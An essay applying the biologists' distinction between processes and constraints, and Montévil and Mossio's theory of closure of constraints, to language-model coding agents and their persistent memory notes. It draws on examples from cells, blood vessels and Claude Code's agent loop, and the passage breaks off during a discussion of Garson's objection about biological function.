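# Processes and constraints in software agent systems

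## The distinction and the systems it is applied to

Theoretical biologists distinguish processes from constraints. A process is a change that transforms, consumes or produces something, such as the breakdown of a sugar in a cell. A constraint alters a process without being changed by it, as an enzyme does when it speeds up that breakdown. The distinction helps to explain how living things maintain themselves. One can also try applying it to software agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by calling for actions and reading the results. Many agents write notes for themselves, and it is hard to say whether such a note is part of a process or a constraint on it. The agent saves a line to a file at the end of one job, and the model reads that line at the start of the next, which changes what the agent does.

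The distinction between processes and constraints matters because one influential account of self-maintenance concerns only constraints. On that account, a system maintains itself when its constraints help to produce one another, and a cycle of processes alone is not enough.

### Why biologists wanted two kinds of cause

In *Closure, causal*, Mossio (2013) traces the idea to Kant, who held that the parts of an organism are causes and effects of one another. In the twentieth century, physiologists and cyberneticists studied self-maintenance as homeostasis, in which feedback holds a quantity steady. Thermostats also do this, but unlike organisms, they do not make their own parts.

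Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, two Chilean biologists, went further in the 1970s with the idea of autopoiesis, or self-making. They described a living system as a network of processes that generate the components and processes that make up the network. Varela called this circular dependence organisational closure. The parts depend on one another in a closed circle, but the system still takes in food and energy and releases waste, as the psychologist Jean Piaget had already stressed.

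Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, object that the theory of autopoiesis leaves closure underspecified. It does not specify which constituents must depend on one another, at what level of description, or how the closed circle is related to the open flow of matter and energy. This makes closure hard to distinguish from any other circular chain of transformations. The definition would cover the water cycle as well as a bacterium, since water evaporates from the sea, falls as rain and runs back to the sea, and each stage depends on the one before.

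Robert Rosen, a mathematical biologist, had an answer to this. Write the change of A into B as a mapping, f: A → B, and ask what causes B. A is the material cause, the stuff that turns into B. The mapping f is the efficient cause, whatever it is that makes A turn into B. In the cell, A might be a sugar and f the enzyme that breaks it down. But something has to make f as well, and something has to make the maker of f, and so on without end. Rosen stopped the regress by bending it into a loop of three mappings:

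- f: A → B (metabolism)
- Φ: B → f (repair)
- B: f → Φ (replication)

Metabolism, f, turns A into B. Repair, Φ, makes f from B. B is also the efficient cause that makes Φ from f. The system therefore makes all its own efficient causes, although A comes from outside. In *Life Itself* (1991), Rosen argued that all organisms, and no other material systems, are "closed to efficient causation" in this sense. The water cycle does not qualify because it is a loop of material causes, in which each stage supplies the material for the next.

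Montévil and Mossio think that Rosen looked for closure in the right place, but that his account is too abstract to be of much use in a laboratory because its mappings do not identify which objects in a real cell play the part of f. This criticism may be a little harsh, since Rosen identified his catalysts with the active sites of enzymes, as Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Genealogies of organizational closure*. But examining a system without enzymes requires a test for what plays that part, and Rosen's example does not provide one.

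Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, adopted from the chemist Peter Atkins the thermodynamic idea that work is a constrained release of energy. Hot gas in the open air spreads in all directions, but the same gas in a cylinder pushes a piston. An engine does not build its own cylinder, whereas a cell uses part of its work to build the structures that will channel the next release of energy. Kauffman summed up this cycle as "Work begets constraints beget work".

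Montévil and Mossio place their proposal at the intersection of Rosen's and Kauffman's ideas. Material causes are the inputs that a process alters or uses up, while efficient causes are constraints, which remain the same in the relevant respects after the process. One can therefore identify Rosen's f in a real system by comparing a candidate's state before and after the process.

Montévil and Mossio's simplest example is an inclined plane. The plane constrains how a ball rolls, but the rolling does not produce or maintain the plane. In a living cell, the constraints and the reactions depend on each other. Enzymes channel the cell's reactions and decay over time. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins, build new enzymes, and the cell can make new ribosomes only because enzymes keep the necessary reactions going. Montévil and Mossio use the term "closure of constraints" for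 a set in which each constraint depends on others and helps produce others.

Montévil and Mossio do not claim that closure is necessary and sufficient for life, and their account is one of several. Rubin and colleagues list eight notions of closure that are in use. Montévil and Mossio's account is appealing for software because it can be applied to each part of a system separately. In a footnote to the 2015 paper, they remark that the components of a computer do not disintegrate when someone disassembles the machine, whereas the parts of an organism depend on the whole for their existence. This is true of hardware and also of files, which can stay on a disk for years without any program using them. But the remark does not address what produces the contents of those files, which in an agent system is sometimes the agent.

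### What a language-model agent consists of

The central part of an agent system is the model, which consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text to work out what text should follow. Training is the long and expensive computation that sets the weights. A program adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text and practice tasks, until the model's output is good enough to use.

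Using a trained model is called inference. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software first splits the input text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and represents each as an integer that points to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model uses these tokens to produce new ones, one at a time, and the software converts the new tokens back into text.

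A model's context is all the text it has when it produces the next token. Earlier events in a job can affect that token only if the context contains some trace of them, so Codex resends the whole conversation with every request. It normally adds new material at the end, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The context window is the maximum length of the context. When a conversation gets close to this limit, Codex replaces the accumulated text with a shorter substitute, a step called compaction.

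A model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* briefly defines an agent as a language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop. An ordinary program has to run that loop. This is the agent code, which engineers often call the harness. It assembles the context, sends it to the model and checks the output for a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names an action such as reading a file or running a command. If there is one, the agent code carries out the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. It can also refuse the action if someone has set its permissions that way. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. A run is one episode of this loop from start to finish, including all its model calls and tool calls.

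### One coding task

*How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, illustrates these parts with an example in which a programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts holds program code, and the tests are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

Before the model produces anything, the agent code builds the context. It adds a system prompt, which describes the product and how the agent should behave, and descriptions of the available tools. It also adds CLAUDE.md, a file where the people on the project write down their conventions. Text that goes into the context at the start of every run is a standing prompt. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* suggests putting lines in CLAUDE.md such as "Run `npm test` before committing", where `npm test` runs the project's tests. In this example,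 the project's file has that line.

The agent code also loads notes from earlier runs. Claude Code keeps these notes in a directory of plain text files. At the start of each run, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index file, whichever is less, into the context. The model can request the other files when it needs them. This directory is a memory store, meaning a collection of files or a database that outlasts a run and that later runs read. The programmer's request comes last.

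Then the loop starts. The model's first output is a tool call for `npm test`. The agent code runs the command and adds the result, three failures, to the context. Next the model outputs calls to read auth.ts and the test file, and the agent code adds their contents to the context. The model then outputs an edit to auth.ts and another call for `npm test`. The agent code changes the file on disk and runs the tests, and this time all three pass. The model's fourth output is a sentence reporting the fix. It contains no tool call, so the run ends.

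Anthropic's example stops there. Suppose that the test output had also shown that the tests need Redis, a small database program, running on the same machine, and that the agent added a line about this to the index file in its memory store before its final reply. That line is the note in the opening question. The next morning, the programmer asks for a new feature in auth.ts. The context of the first run is gone unless someone reopens the old session from its stored record. The edited auth.ts, the standing prompt, the agent code, the weights and the note remain. The agent code loads the note with the rest of the index, and the model's first tool call starts Redis.

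Often more than one agent is at work. An agent can hand part of a job to a subagent, which starts with a fresh context and returns only its final answer, often a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, according to Anthropic. Agents can also work in teams, as Anthropic's *Glossary* describes, where each has a separate context but they exchange messages and share a task list. Agents working side by side on one project usually get separate copies of the code so that they don't overwrite each other's changes. In Claude Code, though, all the copies of a project on one machine share one memory directory. A second agent working on the billing code could therefore find the note about Redis, and even change it, while the first is still running.

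### What engineers mean by a constraint

People who build these systems also use the word "constraint", but in a different sense. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the engineer Thariq Shihipar writes that the company had been "overconstraining" Claude Code, by which he means that the system prompt and project files held too many rules. Anthropic replaced one rule, to write no comments in code by default, with an instruction to match the surrounding code, including its comments. For its newest models, the company cut over 80% of the system prompt and measured no loss on its coding evaluations.

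From here on, "instruction" means a rule of that kind, and "constraint" keeps its biological sense. An instruction is a request in text. Anthropic warns users that the model may fail to comply with what they put in CLAUDE.md, so anyone who needs a guarantee has to enforce the rule in code. A constraint makes a difference to a process and remains unchanged through it, whether or not it forbids anything. A line giving the location of certain project files might therefore be a constraint, even though it forbids nothing. An instruction that sternly prohibits something is not a constraint if it makes no difference to what the model produces.

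### What has to be settled

Rubin and colleagues grant that, in agents built on language models, tool use, feedback from the environment and memory that persists between conversations introduce a kind of circularity. But they argue that these loops "do not regenerate the constraints that make those loops possible". In their view, information and changes of state recur, while the objectives, the training and the computing infrastructure all come from outside. That may well be right for most of the system, but they make the argument in a single paragraph about such systems in general and do not examine the parts separately. The note about Redis is at least an awkward case for their argument, since one run of the agent produced it and it altered how the next run went.

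So we need to identify which parts are constraints, and on which processes. A note can be a constraint only relative to a particular process, just as an enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up but a product of the process that built it.

The enzyme can be both because the two processes have different time scales, where a time scale is the characteristic time a process needs to take effect. A single reaction ends long before the enzyme wears out and the cell has to replace it. It is much less clear whether the time scales stay this separate in an agent system. They seem to in the example, since the agent had finished the note before the run that the note guided. But an agent can also rewrite a note while using it in a run, and so can another agent that shares the file.

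## What makes something a constraint

Montévil and Mossio define a constraint by two conditions, both of which refer to a particular process and a particular time scale. Take a process A→B, in which A becomes B, and a candidate C, such as an enzyme. C is a constraint on A→B at the time scale τ if and only if:

- (I) at τ, the process goes differently under the influence of C than it does without C, as far as B is concerned;
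- (II) at τ, all the features of C that are responsible for this difference stay the same through the process.

The original wording defines both conditions in terms of symmetry. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves the relevant aspects of an object unchanged, such as a quarter turn of a square. If A_C→B_C stands for the process under the influence of C, then condition I is an asymmetry between A→B and A_C→B_C. Condition II is a symmetry of C in time, since C's relevant features are the same before and after the process.

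C may, for example, make B appear sooner or in another place, or only change how probable B is. C has to change what happens to A and B, not merely be present. A cell with an extra molecule is trivially different from the same cell without it, so if presence counted, anything would satisfy condition I.

Condition II covers only the features that produce the difference, so a constraint can change in other ways. The cells in an artery's wall constantly use up oxygen and give off carbon dioxide, but the artery keeps the tube shape that directs the blood. Montévil and Mossio also allow justifiable approximations in both conditions. Their example is the proton, which chemists can treat as permanent even if it disintegrates in the very long run.

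### Blood vessels and enzymes

For the blood vessels, A is oxygen in the lungs and B is oxygen at the body's cells. Without the vessels, oxygen would spread by diffusion instead of travelling along fixed routes that pass close to every cell, so the vessels satisfy condition I. They do this through their spatial structure, which does not change while the oxygen is on its way. *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology* (El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite, 2025) reports that human blood goes round the body three times a minute, so one circuit takes about 20 seconds. Growing new vessels takes far longer.

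An enzyme satisfies condition I because the reaction is faster with it. It also satisfies condition II, though less obviously. The enzyme changes while it works, because it binds to the molecule it acts on and gains or loses electrons and protons. When the reaction is complete, it lets go and returns to its initial configuration. Condition II concerns the whole reaction, so these temporary changes don't violate it.

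The enzyme eventually wears out, so it is a constraint only on timescales longer than binding and release but shorter than its lifetime.

### A time scale is a pace

The time scale of a process describes its pace, not its duration. Montévil and Mossio explain that a common way to find it is to disturb a system and watch it return to equilibrium. If the disturbance shrinks in proportion to exp(−t/τ), where t is the time since it began, τ is the time scale. About 37% of the disturbance remains after one τ, and about 5% after three.

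The time scale τ of a process can be much shorter than its duration. A bacterium with a steady supply of milk sugar can digest it indefinitely, but τ is only the time the cell needs to digest a given quantity. If τ were the full duration, lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar, could not be a constraint on this process, because every lactase molecule would decay before the digestion stopped.

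The time scale also depends on how one defines B. If B is oxygen delivered around the whole body, τ is roughly the time blood takes to complete one circuit. If B is oxygen at the far end of a short piece of vein, τ is only the time it takes to flow through that piece.

Both conditions have to hold at the same τ, whatever its value. A constraint has its effect because its relevant features last while it acts. A blood vessel that lost its shape before the blood got through would not deliver the oxygen.

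### ATP and the heart

ATP is a small molecule that carries energy around the cell. A reaction that uses this energy breaks the ATP down, so ATP is an input to that reaction and not a constraint on it. The cell later rebuilds the ATP with energy from food, but ATP still doesn't count as a constraint, because Montévil and Mossio rule out any loss during the reaction, even one that another process reverses.

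However, they consider ATP a constraint on a longer process, the transfer of energy from the breakdown of sugar to the reaction that needs it. Here A is the energy that the sugar releases and B is the energy that arrives at the reaction. ATP takes up energy and gives it away during the transfer, so, like the enzyme, it ends in the state in which it began. The same molecule doing the same thing can therefore count as an input or a constraint, depending on where the process begins and ends.

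Montévil and Mossio treat the heart's architecture, rather than the whole heart, as the constraint on pumping blood. The whole heart seems not to qualify because it gives some of its own energy to the blood and so could not stay the same. This energy starts in chemical form in the heart's muscle cells (A) and ends as the motion of the blood (B). The heart's architecture directs the conversion through the fibres that contract, the shape of the chambers and the tissue that conducts the electrical signal. After a beat, the muscle cells have less fuel and more waste, but the architecture is approximately unchanged.

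The question "Is the heart a constraint?" is therefore badly posed, because the heart contains both an input (its fuel) and a constraint (its architecture).

### Channelling a flow without feeding it

No matter or usable energy passes from the relevant features of a constraint into the process. If it did, the process would deplete those features, and condition II would fail. Montévil and Mossio argue that a constraint can still affect the process because it channels a flow that comes from somewhere else. The vessels direct the blood, and the enzyme gives the reaction an easier path. The full balance of atoms in the reaction doesn't need to include the enzyme.

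A constraint in this sense is still a cause, because anything without an effect on the process fails Montévil and Mossio's condition I. Ross, a philosopher of science, notes that scientists often leave the term "constraint" unclear and use it inconsistently. She asks why scientists sometimes hold constraints causally responsible for outcomes if constraints that explain things are never causes.

Philosophers also disagree about whether constraints mainly restrict what can happen or make new things possible. Alicia Juarrero argued in 1999 that the constraints in living things are generative, meaning they enable outcomes that could not otherwise occur. But an enzyme usually speeds up a reaction that could happen without it but might take centuries. Montévil and Mossio conclude that the two descriptions apply to different time scales. Over very long times, most constraints are limiting, since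 they steer a process towards one of several outcomes that were possible anyway. Over the time in which a cell has to stay alive, the same constraints are generative, because without them the outcome would practically never occur.

### Inputs, bystanders and slow things

An input can also affect how a process goes. A cell with more sugar often breaks it down faster because more molecules are available to react. *Glycemia Regulation* (Bich, Mossio and Soto, 2020), a paper on how mammals control their blood sugar, distinguishes this kind of change from the action of a constraint. The extra sugar satisfies condition I, but the process uses it up.

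Other objects stay the same during a process but have no effect on it, so they are not constraints on it. For example, an enzyme for an unrelated reaction constrains that reaction but has no effect on the sugar. Lactase is also not a constraint in a bacterium that has no milk sugar to digest.

People most easily mistake something for a constraint when it changes slowly. The liver releases sugar into the blood from a store of glycogen. This store is not a constraint on the release, because the process uses it up, even though it hardly shrinks in the time it takes to release a little sugar. A larger store would only take longer to run out. The enzymes that split sugar off the glycogen are constraints, since they do not themselves become blood sugar.

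### Three steps for testing a candidate

Bich and colleagues apply the definition by identifying the processes that involve glucose, then the time scales of these processes, and then the constraints that act on them. They list seven processes, each with its own constraints. For example, proteins in the cell membrane constrain the uptake of glucose into cells, while the blood vessels constrain its transport around the body.

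For a single candidate C, the method comes down to three steps:

1. Name A, B and τ.
2. Remove C, or replace it with something else, and see whether B changes.
3. Identify the features of C that made the difference, and compare them before and after the process.

The order of the steps is important. ATP has no definite status until the first step is done. The second step identifies which features to compare in the third, which is necessary because almost any object will have changed in some respect.

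Replacing a candidate constraint is often more informative than removing it. An animal without blood vessels would die, which shows that the vessels matter but gives little evidence of how. If a biologist instead swaps an enzyme for a variant with one altered part and the reaction slows down, that part is probably one of the relevant features.

Another weakness of removal is that it can show that something makes a difference without showing how. Experimenters have blocked the action of insulin and of glucagon in mice, and Bich and colleagues take the results as an approximation of how glucose metabolism would run without these two hormones. Insulin helps glucose enter muscle and fat cells. It also holds back the release of glucagon, which makes the liver put more glucose into the blood. An animal that loses its insulin therefore has high blood sugar for at least two reasons, one of which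 works through a different hormone, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

The comparison before and after also needs care when something other than the process interferes. El-Hani and colleagues quote a 2013 definition by Mossio and two colleagues, which says that C must not be "locally affected" by the process in the properties relevant to C's effect. If an injury narrows an artery while blood is flowing through it, the flow did not cause the change, so the artery might still meet this condition. The 2015 definition seems stricter because it requires the relevant features to last for as long as C acts, and an artery that changes shape halfway does not have one steady effect on the flow. The stricter reading is safer here, especially for files that several agents can edit at once.

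### Whether the observer decides

An enzyme is a constraint at one time scale and not at another, so its status depends partly on who is describing the cell. That person chooses which process to study, and the choice fixes the time scale, as with the whole circulation and the short piece of vein. They also decide how much change is too much, and two careful biologists could draw that line in different places.

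Once people have named A and B, they can't choose the rest. They have to measure how fast the process goes and find out whether C affected it and whether C changed. Two people can give different answers about the enzyme and both be right if one means a single reaction and the other means a month in the life of the cell, because they are asking about different processes.

A good reason to require the same τ for both conditions is that it prevents an observer from turning an input into a constraint by picking a convenient interval. Over a short enough interval, almost no sugar is broken down, but almost no product appears either. The sugar has then made almost no difference to B, so it does not count as a constraint on its own breakdown. An input's effect and its loss grow together, because making more product uses up more sugar. An enzyme, however, can process one molecule after another and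 still be the same enzyme.

Montévil and Mossio argue that whether something is a constraint depends on the time scale but, at least to a first approximation, not on the level of detail or the spatial scale. This is why, of the three, only the time scale appears in the definition. A blood vessel, for example, keeps its shape whether a biologist describes it as a smooth tube or as thousands of cells stuck together to form one.

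Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, is less worried about the observer's role. He interprets the work of Montévil, Mossio and their collaborators as model-building, and every model simplifies. He borrows the biologist Richard Levins's view that a model cannot maximise generality, realism and precision all at once, and he takes this theory to be built for generality. Justin Garson objects that closure of constraints then applies to many simple systems that are plainly not alive. Rider replies that one should judge the theory by how well it guides experiments, not treat it as a definition that a few counterexamples could refute.

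That defence seems reasonable in biology, where researchers can find out whether a model helps them. It helps less with a single disputed case, because a theory can be very useful in general and still leave open whether this particular C changed too much. The best one can do is state the permitted amount of change before making the comparison, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards to get the preferred answer.

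### Whether constraints are just slow processes

Some philosophers of biology would object to the distinction between processes and constraints. In *A Manifesto for a Processual Philosophy of Biology*, Dupré and Nicholson (2018) argue that the living world consists of processes, not things, and that nature is made of processes "all the way down". One of their main reasons is metabolism, since an organism must constantly take in and transform material to continue existing. In their view, what looks like a thing is a process that has become stable for a while. The stability can last minutes for a molecule of messenger RNA (the working copy of a gene), a few months for a red blood cell, or several thousand years for a giant sequoia.

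If so, an enzyme is a process too, and perhaps the difference between a process and a constraint is only a difference in speed.

Most of the reply comes from Dupré and Nicholson, who accept that biologists can treat enzymes as things because enzymes are stable on the time scale of the reactions they speed up. This is very close to condition II. The definition does not require C to be a thing in any deep sense, and Montévil and Mossio explicitly allow both structures and patterns of activity to act as constraints.

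Even so, "slow process" would be a poor definition of a constraint. Because it leaves out condition I, it would include every slow change in the body that has no bearing on the reaction. It would also include the shrinking store of glycogen. It also describes the enzyme badly, since an enzyme changes quickly during a reaction and qualifies because it changes back. A constraint is a role that something has in relation to a particular process, and a philosopher who thinks everything is a process can accept that some processes have this role and others do not.

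*Substances, Agents and Processes* (2019) defends the older idea that organisms are substances against three arguments for the process view in Dupré and Nicholson's book. The definition of a constraint does not depend on which view is right, because both sides can agree that the enzyme has the same configuration after the reaction as before.

The outer membrane of an amoeba is a good test of the distinction because it appears to be both a process and a constraint. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, describes it as a long-lived constraint on what the cell exchanges with its surroundings, and also as a process, because the cell's molecules continuously produce and repair it. She concludes that the difference between processes and constraints is a matter of time scale.

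When food molecules move from outside a cell (A) to inside it (B), the membrane affects which molecules get in and how fast. It is as permeable after a molecule crosses as it was before, so it is a constraint on the crossing. When loose fats and proteins inside the cell (A) are built into the membrane (B), at the slower time scale of building and repair, the membrane is the product and other parts of the cell act as the constraints.

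The membrane is a constraint on the crossing of food and a product of repair at the same time, because repair continues while food is crossing. The two processes run at different speeds, but time scale alone does not separate the membrane's roles, so one also has to say which process one means. Repair eventually replaces all of the membrane's original molecules, a few at a time. The membrane still constrains the crossing, because only its permeability has to stay the same, and only for as long as a molecule takes to get through.

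## How constraints produce one another, and what closure requires

The repair that keeps an amoeba's membrane working needs constraints of its own, such as the enzymes that speed up the making of new fats. Montévil and Mossio build their account of closure out of relations like this one, in which one constraint channels the process that produces or repairs another. They call this relation dependence. C1 depends on C2 if and only if:

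- C1 is a constraint at a time scale τ1;
- C2 is a constraint, at a time scale τ2, on a process that produces features of C1 that matter for its role at τ1, and these features would not appear without that process.

An enzyme, for instance, depends on both the ribosomes that build it and the messenger RNA whose sequence they follow. Both count as constraints because building the enzyme doesn't use them up.

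Dependence between constraints is different from dependence between processes. Cells break sugar down in a chain of reactions, each with its own enzyme, and each reaction makes the input for the next. The later reactions depend on the earlier ones, but this alone does not make the later enzymes depend on the earlier enzymes. The earlier reactions make the material the later enzymes work on, and something else makes the enzymes.

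Like any constraint, C2 loses no matter while it acts, but over longer times some of its matter may end up in C1. When an enzyme breaks down, its amino acids return to the cell's stock, and the cell may build them into another enzyme that the first one helped to make. Montévil and Mossio treat this as irrelevant to C1's dependence on C2, since the old enzyme then only supplies material.

### Direct dependence

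A cell makes an enzyme in several steps. Ribosomes string amino acids together, and other proteins then help the string fold into its working shape. Montévil and Mossio say that a constraint C1 depends directly on a constraint C2 if C2 channels the last step for at least one relevant feature of C1, meaning that no other process that contributes to this feature at τ2 comes later.

The shape of the enzyme therefore depends directly on the proteins that act at the end of folding and only indirectly on the messenger RNA. But the number of copies of the enzyme that the cell makes depends directly on the RNA. So the distinction between direct and indirect dependence, like the definition of a constraint, applies to a particular feature.

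The requirement separates tightly organised systems from loose partnerships. Montévil and Mossio imagine a group in which some people hunt and others cook. Everyone's upkeep depends on both activities, but cooking comes after hunting, so the dependence on the hunters is presumably indirect. They admit they have no theoretical justification for giving direct dependence this importance, but they conjecture that something as complex as an organism could not hold together if its parts had only loose control over one another's upkeep.

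### Slow and fast dependence

In slow dependence, the process that makes a constraint is slower than the process the constraint channels (τ2 > τ1). The enzyme, for example, stays the same throughout a reaction because the cell takes much longer to replace it.

In fast dependence the order is reversed (τ2 < τ1). Montévil and Mossio's example is alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that constrains bone mineralisation, the process in which new bone hardens. Cells make the enzyme by ordinary protein synthesis, which is faster than mineralisation. The amount of enzyme could therefore change a great deal before the bone hardens, and it stays constant only if cells keep producing the enzyme steadily.

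The steadiness is statistical. Suppose cells release 100 molecules of the enzyme an hour on average, and each molecule lasts 100 hours on average. If the molecules come and go independently, their number settles at around 10,000 and typically varies by about 100, the square root of 10,000, or 1%. The constraint is the population of molecules, which lasts until the bone hardens even though no single molecule does. If the cells stopped making the enzyme, most of it would be gone within a few days.

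The enzyme has to be produced continually because it is short-lived. A plaster cast sets in minutes and then holds a broken bone in place for weeks while it heals. The hands that shape it channel a much faster process than the cast does, so this is also fast dependence, but nobody has to keep plastering. Fast dependence always requires the relevant features to last as long as the slower process needs them. That takes steady production if the constraint is perishable, though a durable one may need to be made only once.

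### The definition of closure

A set of constraints realises what Montévil and Mossio call overall closure if every member meets two conditions:

- it depends directly on at least one other member;
- at least one other member depends on it, directly or indirectly.

The closure is strict if one also cannot split the set into two closed sets. Without this condition, two bacteria that did not interact would count as one closed system.

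Montévil and Mossio illustrate the definition with a network of five constraints. C2, C3 and C4 form a loop, in which C4 channels the process that makes C3, C3 channels the one that makes C2, and C2 channels the one that makes C4. These three are the system. C1 and C5 belong to its surroundings, because C1 depends on another constraint but helps to produce none, and C5 helps to produce another but depends on none of the five.

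A closed system can still need constraints from outside, such as C5, just as it needs food and energy. Closure cannot be seen at any single moment, because the constraints act at different times and speeds. Montévil and Mossio say that describing closure in an adult mammal requires considering processes that take a fraction of a second and others that take a large part of the animal's life.

### Why a closed loop needs both kinds of dependence

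Every constraint in a closed set has a time scale at which it acts and a time scale at which a process produces it. Montévil and Mossio state that any closed set must include at least one constraint produced by a process faster than the one it channels, and at least one produced by a process slower than the one it channels. They do not prove this, but it follows from a short argument.

Suppose that C2, C3 and C4 act at the time scales τ2, τ3 and τ4. Since C3 channels the process that makes C2, the cell makes C2 at the scale τ3. In the same way, it makes C3 at τ4 and C4 at τ2. Now take the scale at which each constraint acts, subtract the scale of its production, and add up the results:

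(τ2 − τ3) + (τ3 − τ4) + (τ4 − τ2) = 0

Every time scale appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is zero whatever the values are. A positive difference means fast dependence and a negative one means slow dependence. Numbers that add up to zero cannot all be positive or all be negative, so unless every difference is zero, the loop contains both kinds. Some invented values show how this works:

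| Constraint | Acts over | Time to make it | Difference | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 1 minute | 1 hour | −59 minutes | slow |
| C3 | 1 hour | 1 day | −23 hours | slow |
| C4 | 1 day | 1 minute | +23 hours 59 minutes | fast |

The argument works for a loop of any length. Dependencies in real organisms are more complicated than a single loop, since many constraints depend on the same membrane or the same ribosomes. But any finite closed set contains a loop, because repeatedly moving from a member to one on which it directly depends must eventually lead back to a member already visited. The sum around that loop is zero.

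If every difference is zero, all the processes in the loop run at the same pace. Montévil and Mossio leave this case out, because they introduce dependence with two processes at different time scales. The case would also be awkward, because each constraint would have to stay the same over the same period in which another process was making it. That is possible only if replacement keeps up with decay throughout.

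The argument also assumes that each constraint acts at a single time scale, and many act at more than one. A cell's membrane affects a molecule's crossing in much less than a second, and it also holds the cell's enzymes together for the hours in which the cell grows. The sum is still zero if, for each constraint, one uses the time scale of the process that makes the next constraint in the loop, but it need not be zero if one uses another process. Suppose that X and Y each channel the production of the other, which takes a day, and that each also speeds up a reaction that takes a second. Both differences are zero if one uses the production processes, which form the loop. If one instead uses the one-second reactions, which are outside the loop, both X and Y are slow to make by comparison, and there seems to be no fast dependence.

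Every constraint must keep its relevant features at the time scale of the process it channels. Alkaline phosphatase does so even though cells make it quickly. Constraints are often said to be slower than the processes they act on, but this is true only of slow dependence. Wilson and Prescott (2022), in *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure*, give a looser summary, in which each constraint is slower in depending on one constraint and faster in generating another. On the most natural reading, every constraint in the loop would be slower than the one it depends on. That is impossible, because following the loop all the way around would make each constraint slower than itself.

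### How a fast process can shape a slow one

Wilson and Prescott's simulation is more helpful than their summary because it shows how a fast process can guide a slow one. They adapted it from Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan's model, in which learning within a lifetime speeds up evolution even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned.

The simulated system is a row of 20 variables. A slow process sets some of them to 0 or 1 and leaves the rest open. At each slow step, a fast process gives the open variables random values, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it reaches the target, in which all 20 variables are 1. The slow process then keeps its new arrangement with probability 1/(1 + e^(50x)), where x is the change from the previous search in the fraction of the 1,000 tries used. It therefore has a less than 1% chance of keeping an arrangement that makes the search 100 tries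 longer, and a more than 99% chance of keeping one that makes it 100 tries shorter. If neither search finds the target, the chance is 50%.

With all 20 variables open, a random try has about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the target. With ten variables fixed at 1 and the other ten open, the chance is one in 1,024, so a search of 1,000 tries succeeds about 62% of the time. If any variable is fixed at 0, the search cannot succeed.

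In the run that Wilson and Prescott plot, the slow process wanders at random until step 884, when the fast search first reaches the target. After that, the slow process quickly sets more variables to 1 and the searches get shorter. The slow process is affected only by how long the search took, and never receives the values the fast process found. The search time is enough because setting an open variable to 1 makes the search easier and setting it to 0 makes it fail.

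Wilson and Prescott conclude that a fast process can constrain a slow one if the slow process in some way measures what the fast one has accumulated over time. This seems right, and it fits the bone example, where hardening depends on the amount of enzyme over a long period and hardly at all on any one molecule.

The simulation is weaker evidence about closure, even though the paper presents it as a model of closure. Its two processes influence each other, but production goes only one way. The slow process produces the arrangement from which each search starts, while the search only affects which arrangements survive. The slow process does not produce the random search itself, which the programmers wrote along with the rule for keeping arrangements.

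### Circles that are not closure

Feedback is also mutual influence without mutual production. A thermostat affects a room's temperature and responds to it, but does not make its own parts. Rider repeats a simpler example from Mossio and Moreno, a frictionless billiard table on which the balls collide forever. Each collision leads to others, but collisions do not produce the balls or maintain the table.

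The water cycle involves production, but its stages only supply one another with material. Montévil and Mossio exclude it from closure because the stages do not constrain one another. The constraints on the cycle, such as the shape of the ground, come from outside, and so does the sunlight that drives it.

A riverbed is a less straightforward case because the water it channels also carves it over centuries, so the flow helps produce one of its own constraints. The definition of closure still excludes a single bed, because each constraint has to depend on at least one other constraint. But this exclusion depends on counting the bed as one constraint. If the shape of an upper stretch affected how the river carved a lower stretch, and vice versa, one could describe the stretches as two constraints that depend on each other.

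The older idea of closure, in which processes produce one another, does not distinguish these cases from a cell. Ward (2026), in *Modeling non-dual awareness via constraint closure*, a paper on meditation, quotes the philosopher Kathryn Nave's complaint that closure of processes is "too general to distinguish living, intentional, or cognitive systems from the merely organized". Nave also points out that an organism's processes keep changing. This makes it hard to describe a fixed network of processes that is specific enough to pick out one organism and still allows for those changes. Under closure of constraints, the processes can vary as long as the system keeps renewing the constraints that channel them.

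### Which set is the closed one

Even when constraints form a closed loop, it may be unclear where the system ends. Hernández and Vecchi (2019), in *The Interactive Construction of Biological Individuality Through Biotic Entrenchment*, consider two organisms that come to share a constraint and can no longer maintain themselves separately. The closed system could be either organism or the partnership.

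Montévil and Mossio's rule is to choose the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description. The heart and the lungs depend on each other, but only the whole set of organs is closed. If two organisms depended closely on each other, the rule would oddly imply that neither was closed by itself. Montévil and Mossio therefore add a graded measure, the tendency to closure. It tracks how many new dependences each small expansion adds as an imagined volume grows to include both organisms. The number rises inside the first organism, drops sharply at its edge and rises again inside the second. This gives each organism a visible boundary, although both belong to one closed system.

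### Whether the theory admits too much

Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, argues that theories of this family give too liberal an account of biological function. Montévil and Mossio, for instance, hold that a constraint has a function when it is part of a closed system, so the heart's function is what it contributes to the body that maintains it.

Garson begins with an old example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse. A laboratory hose springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because of what it does, but knocking out scientists is not its function. The definition of closure can exclude this case because no second constraint both produces the hole and depends on it. The hole channels the gas, but the gas only stops people from closing the hole and did not make it.

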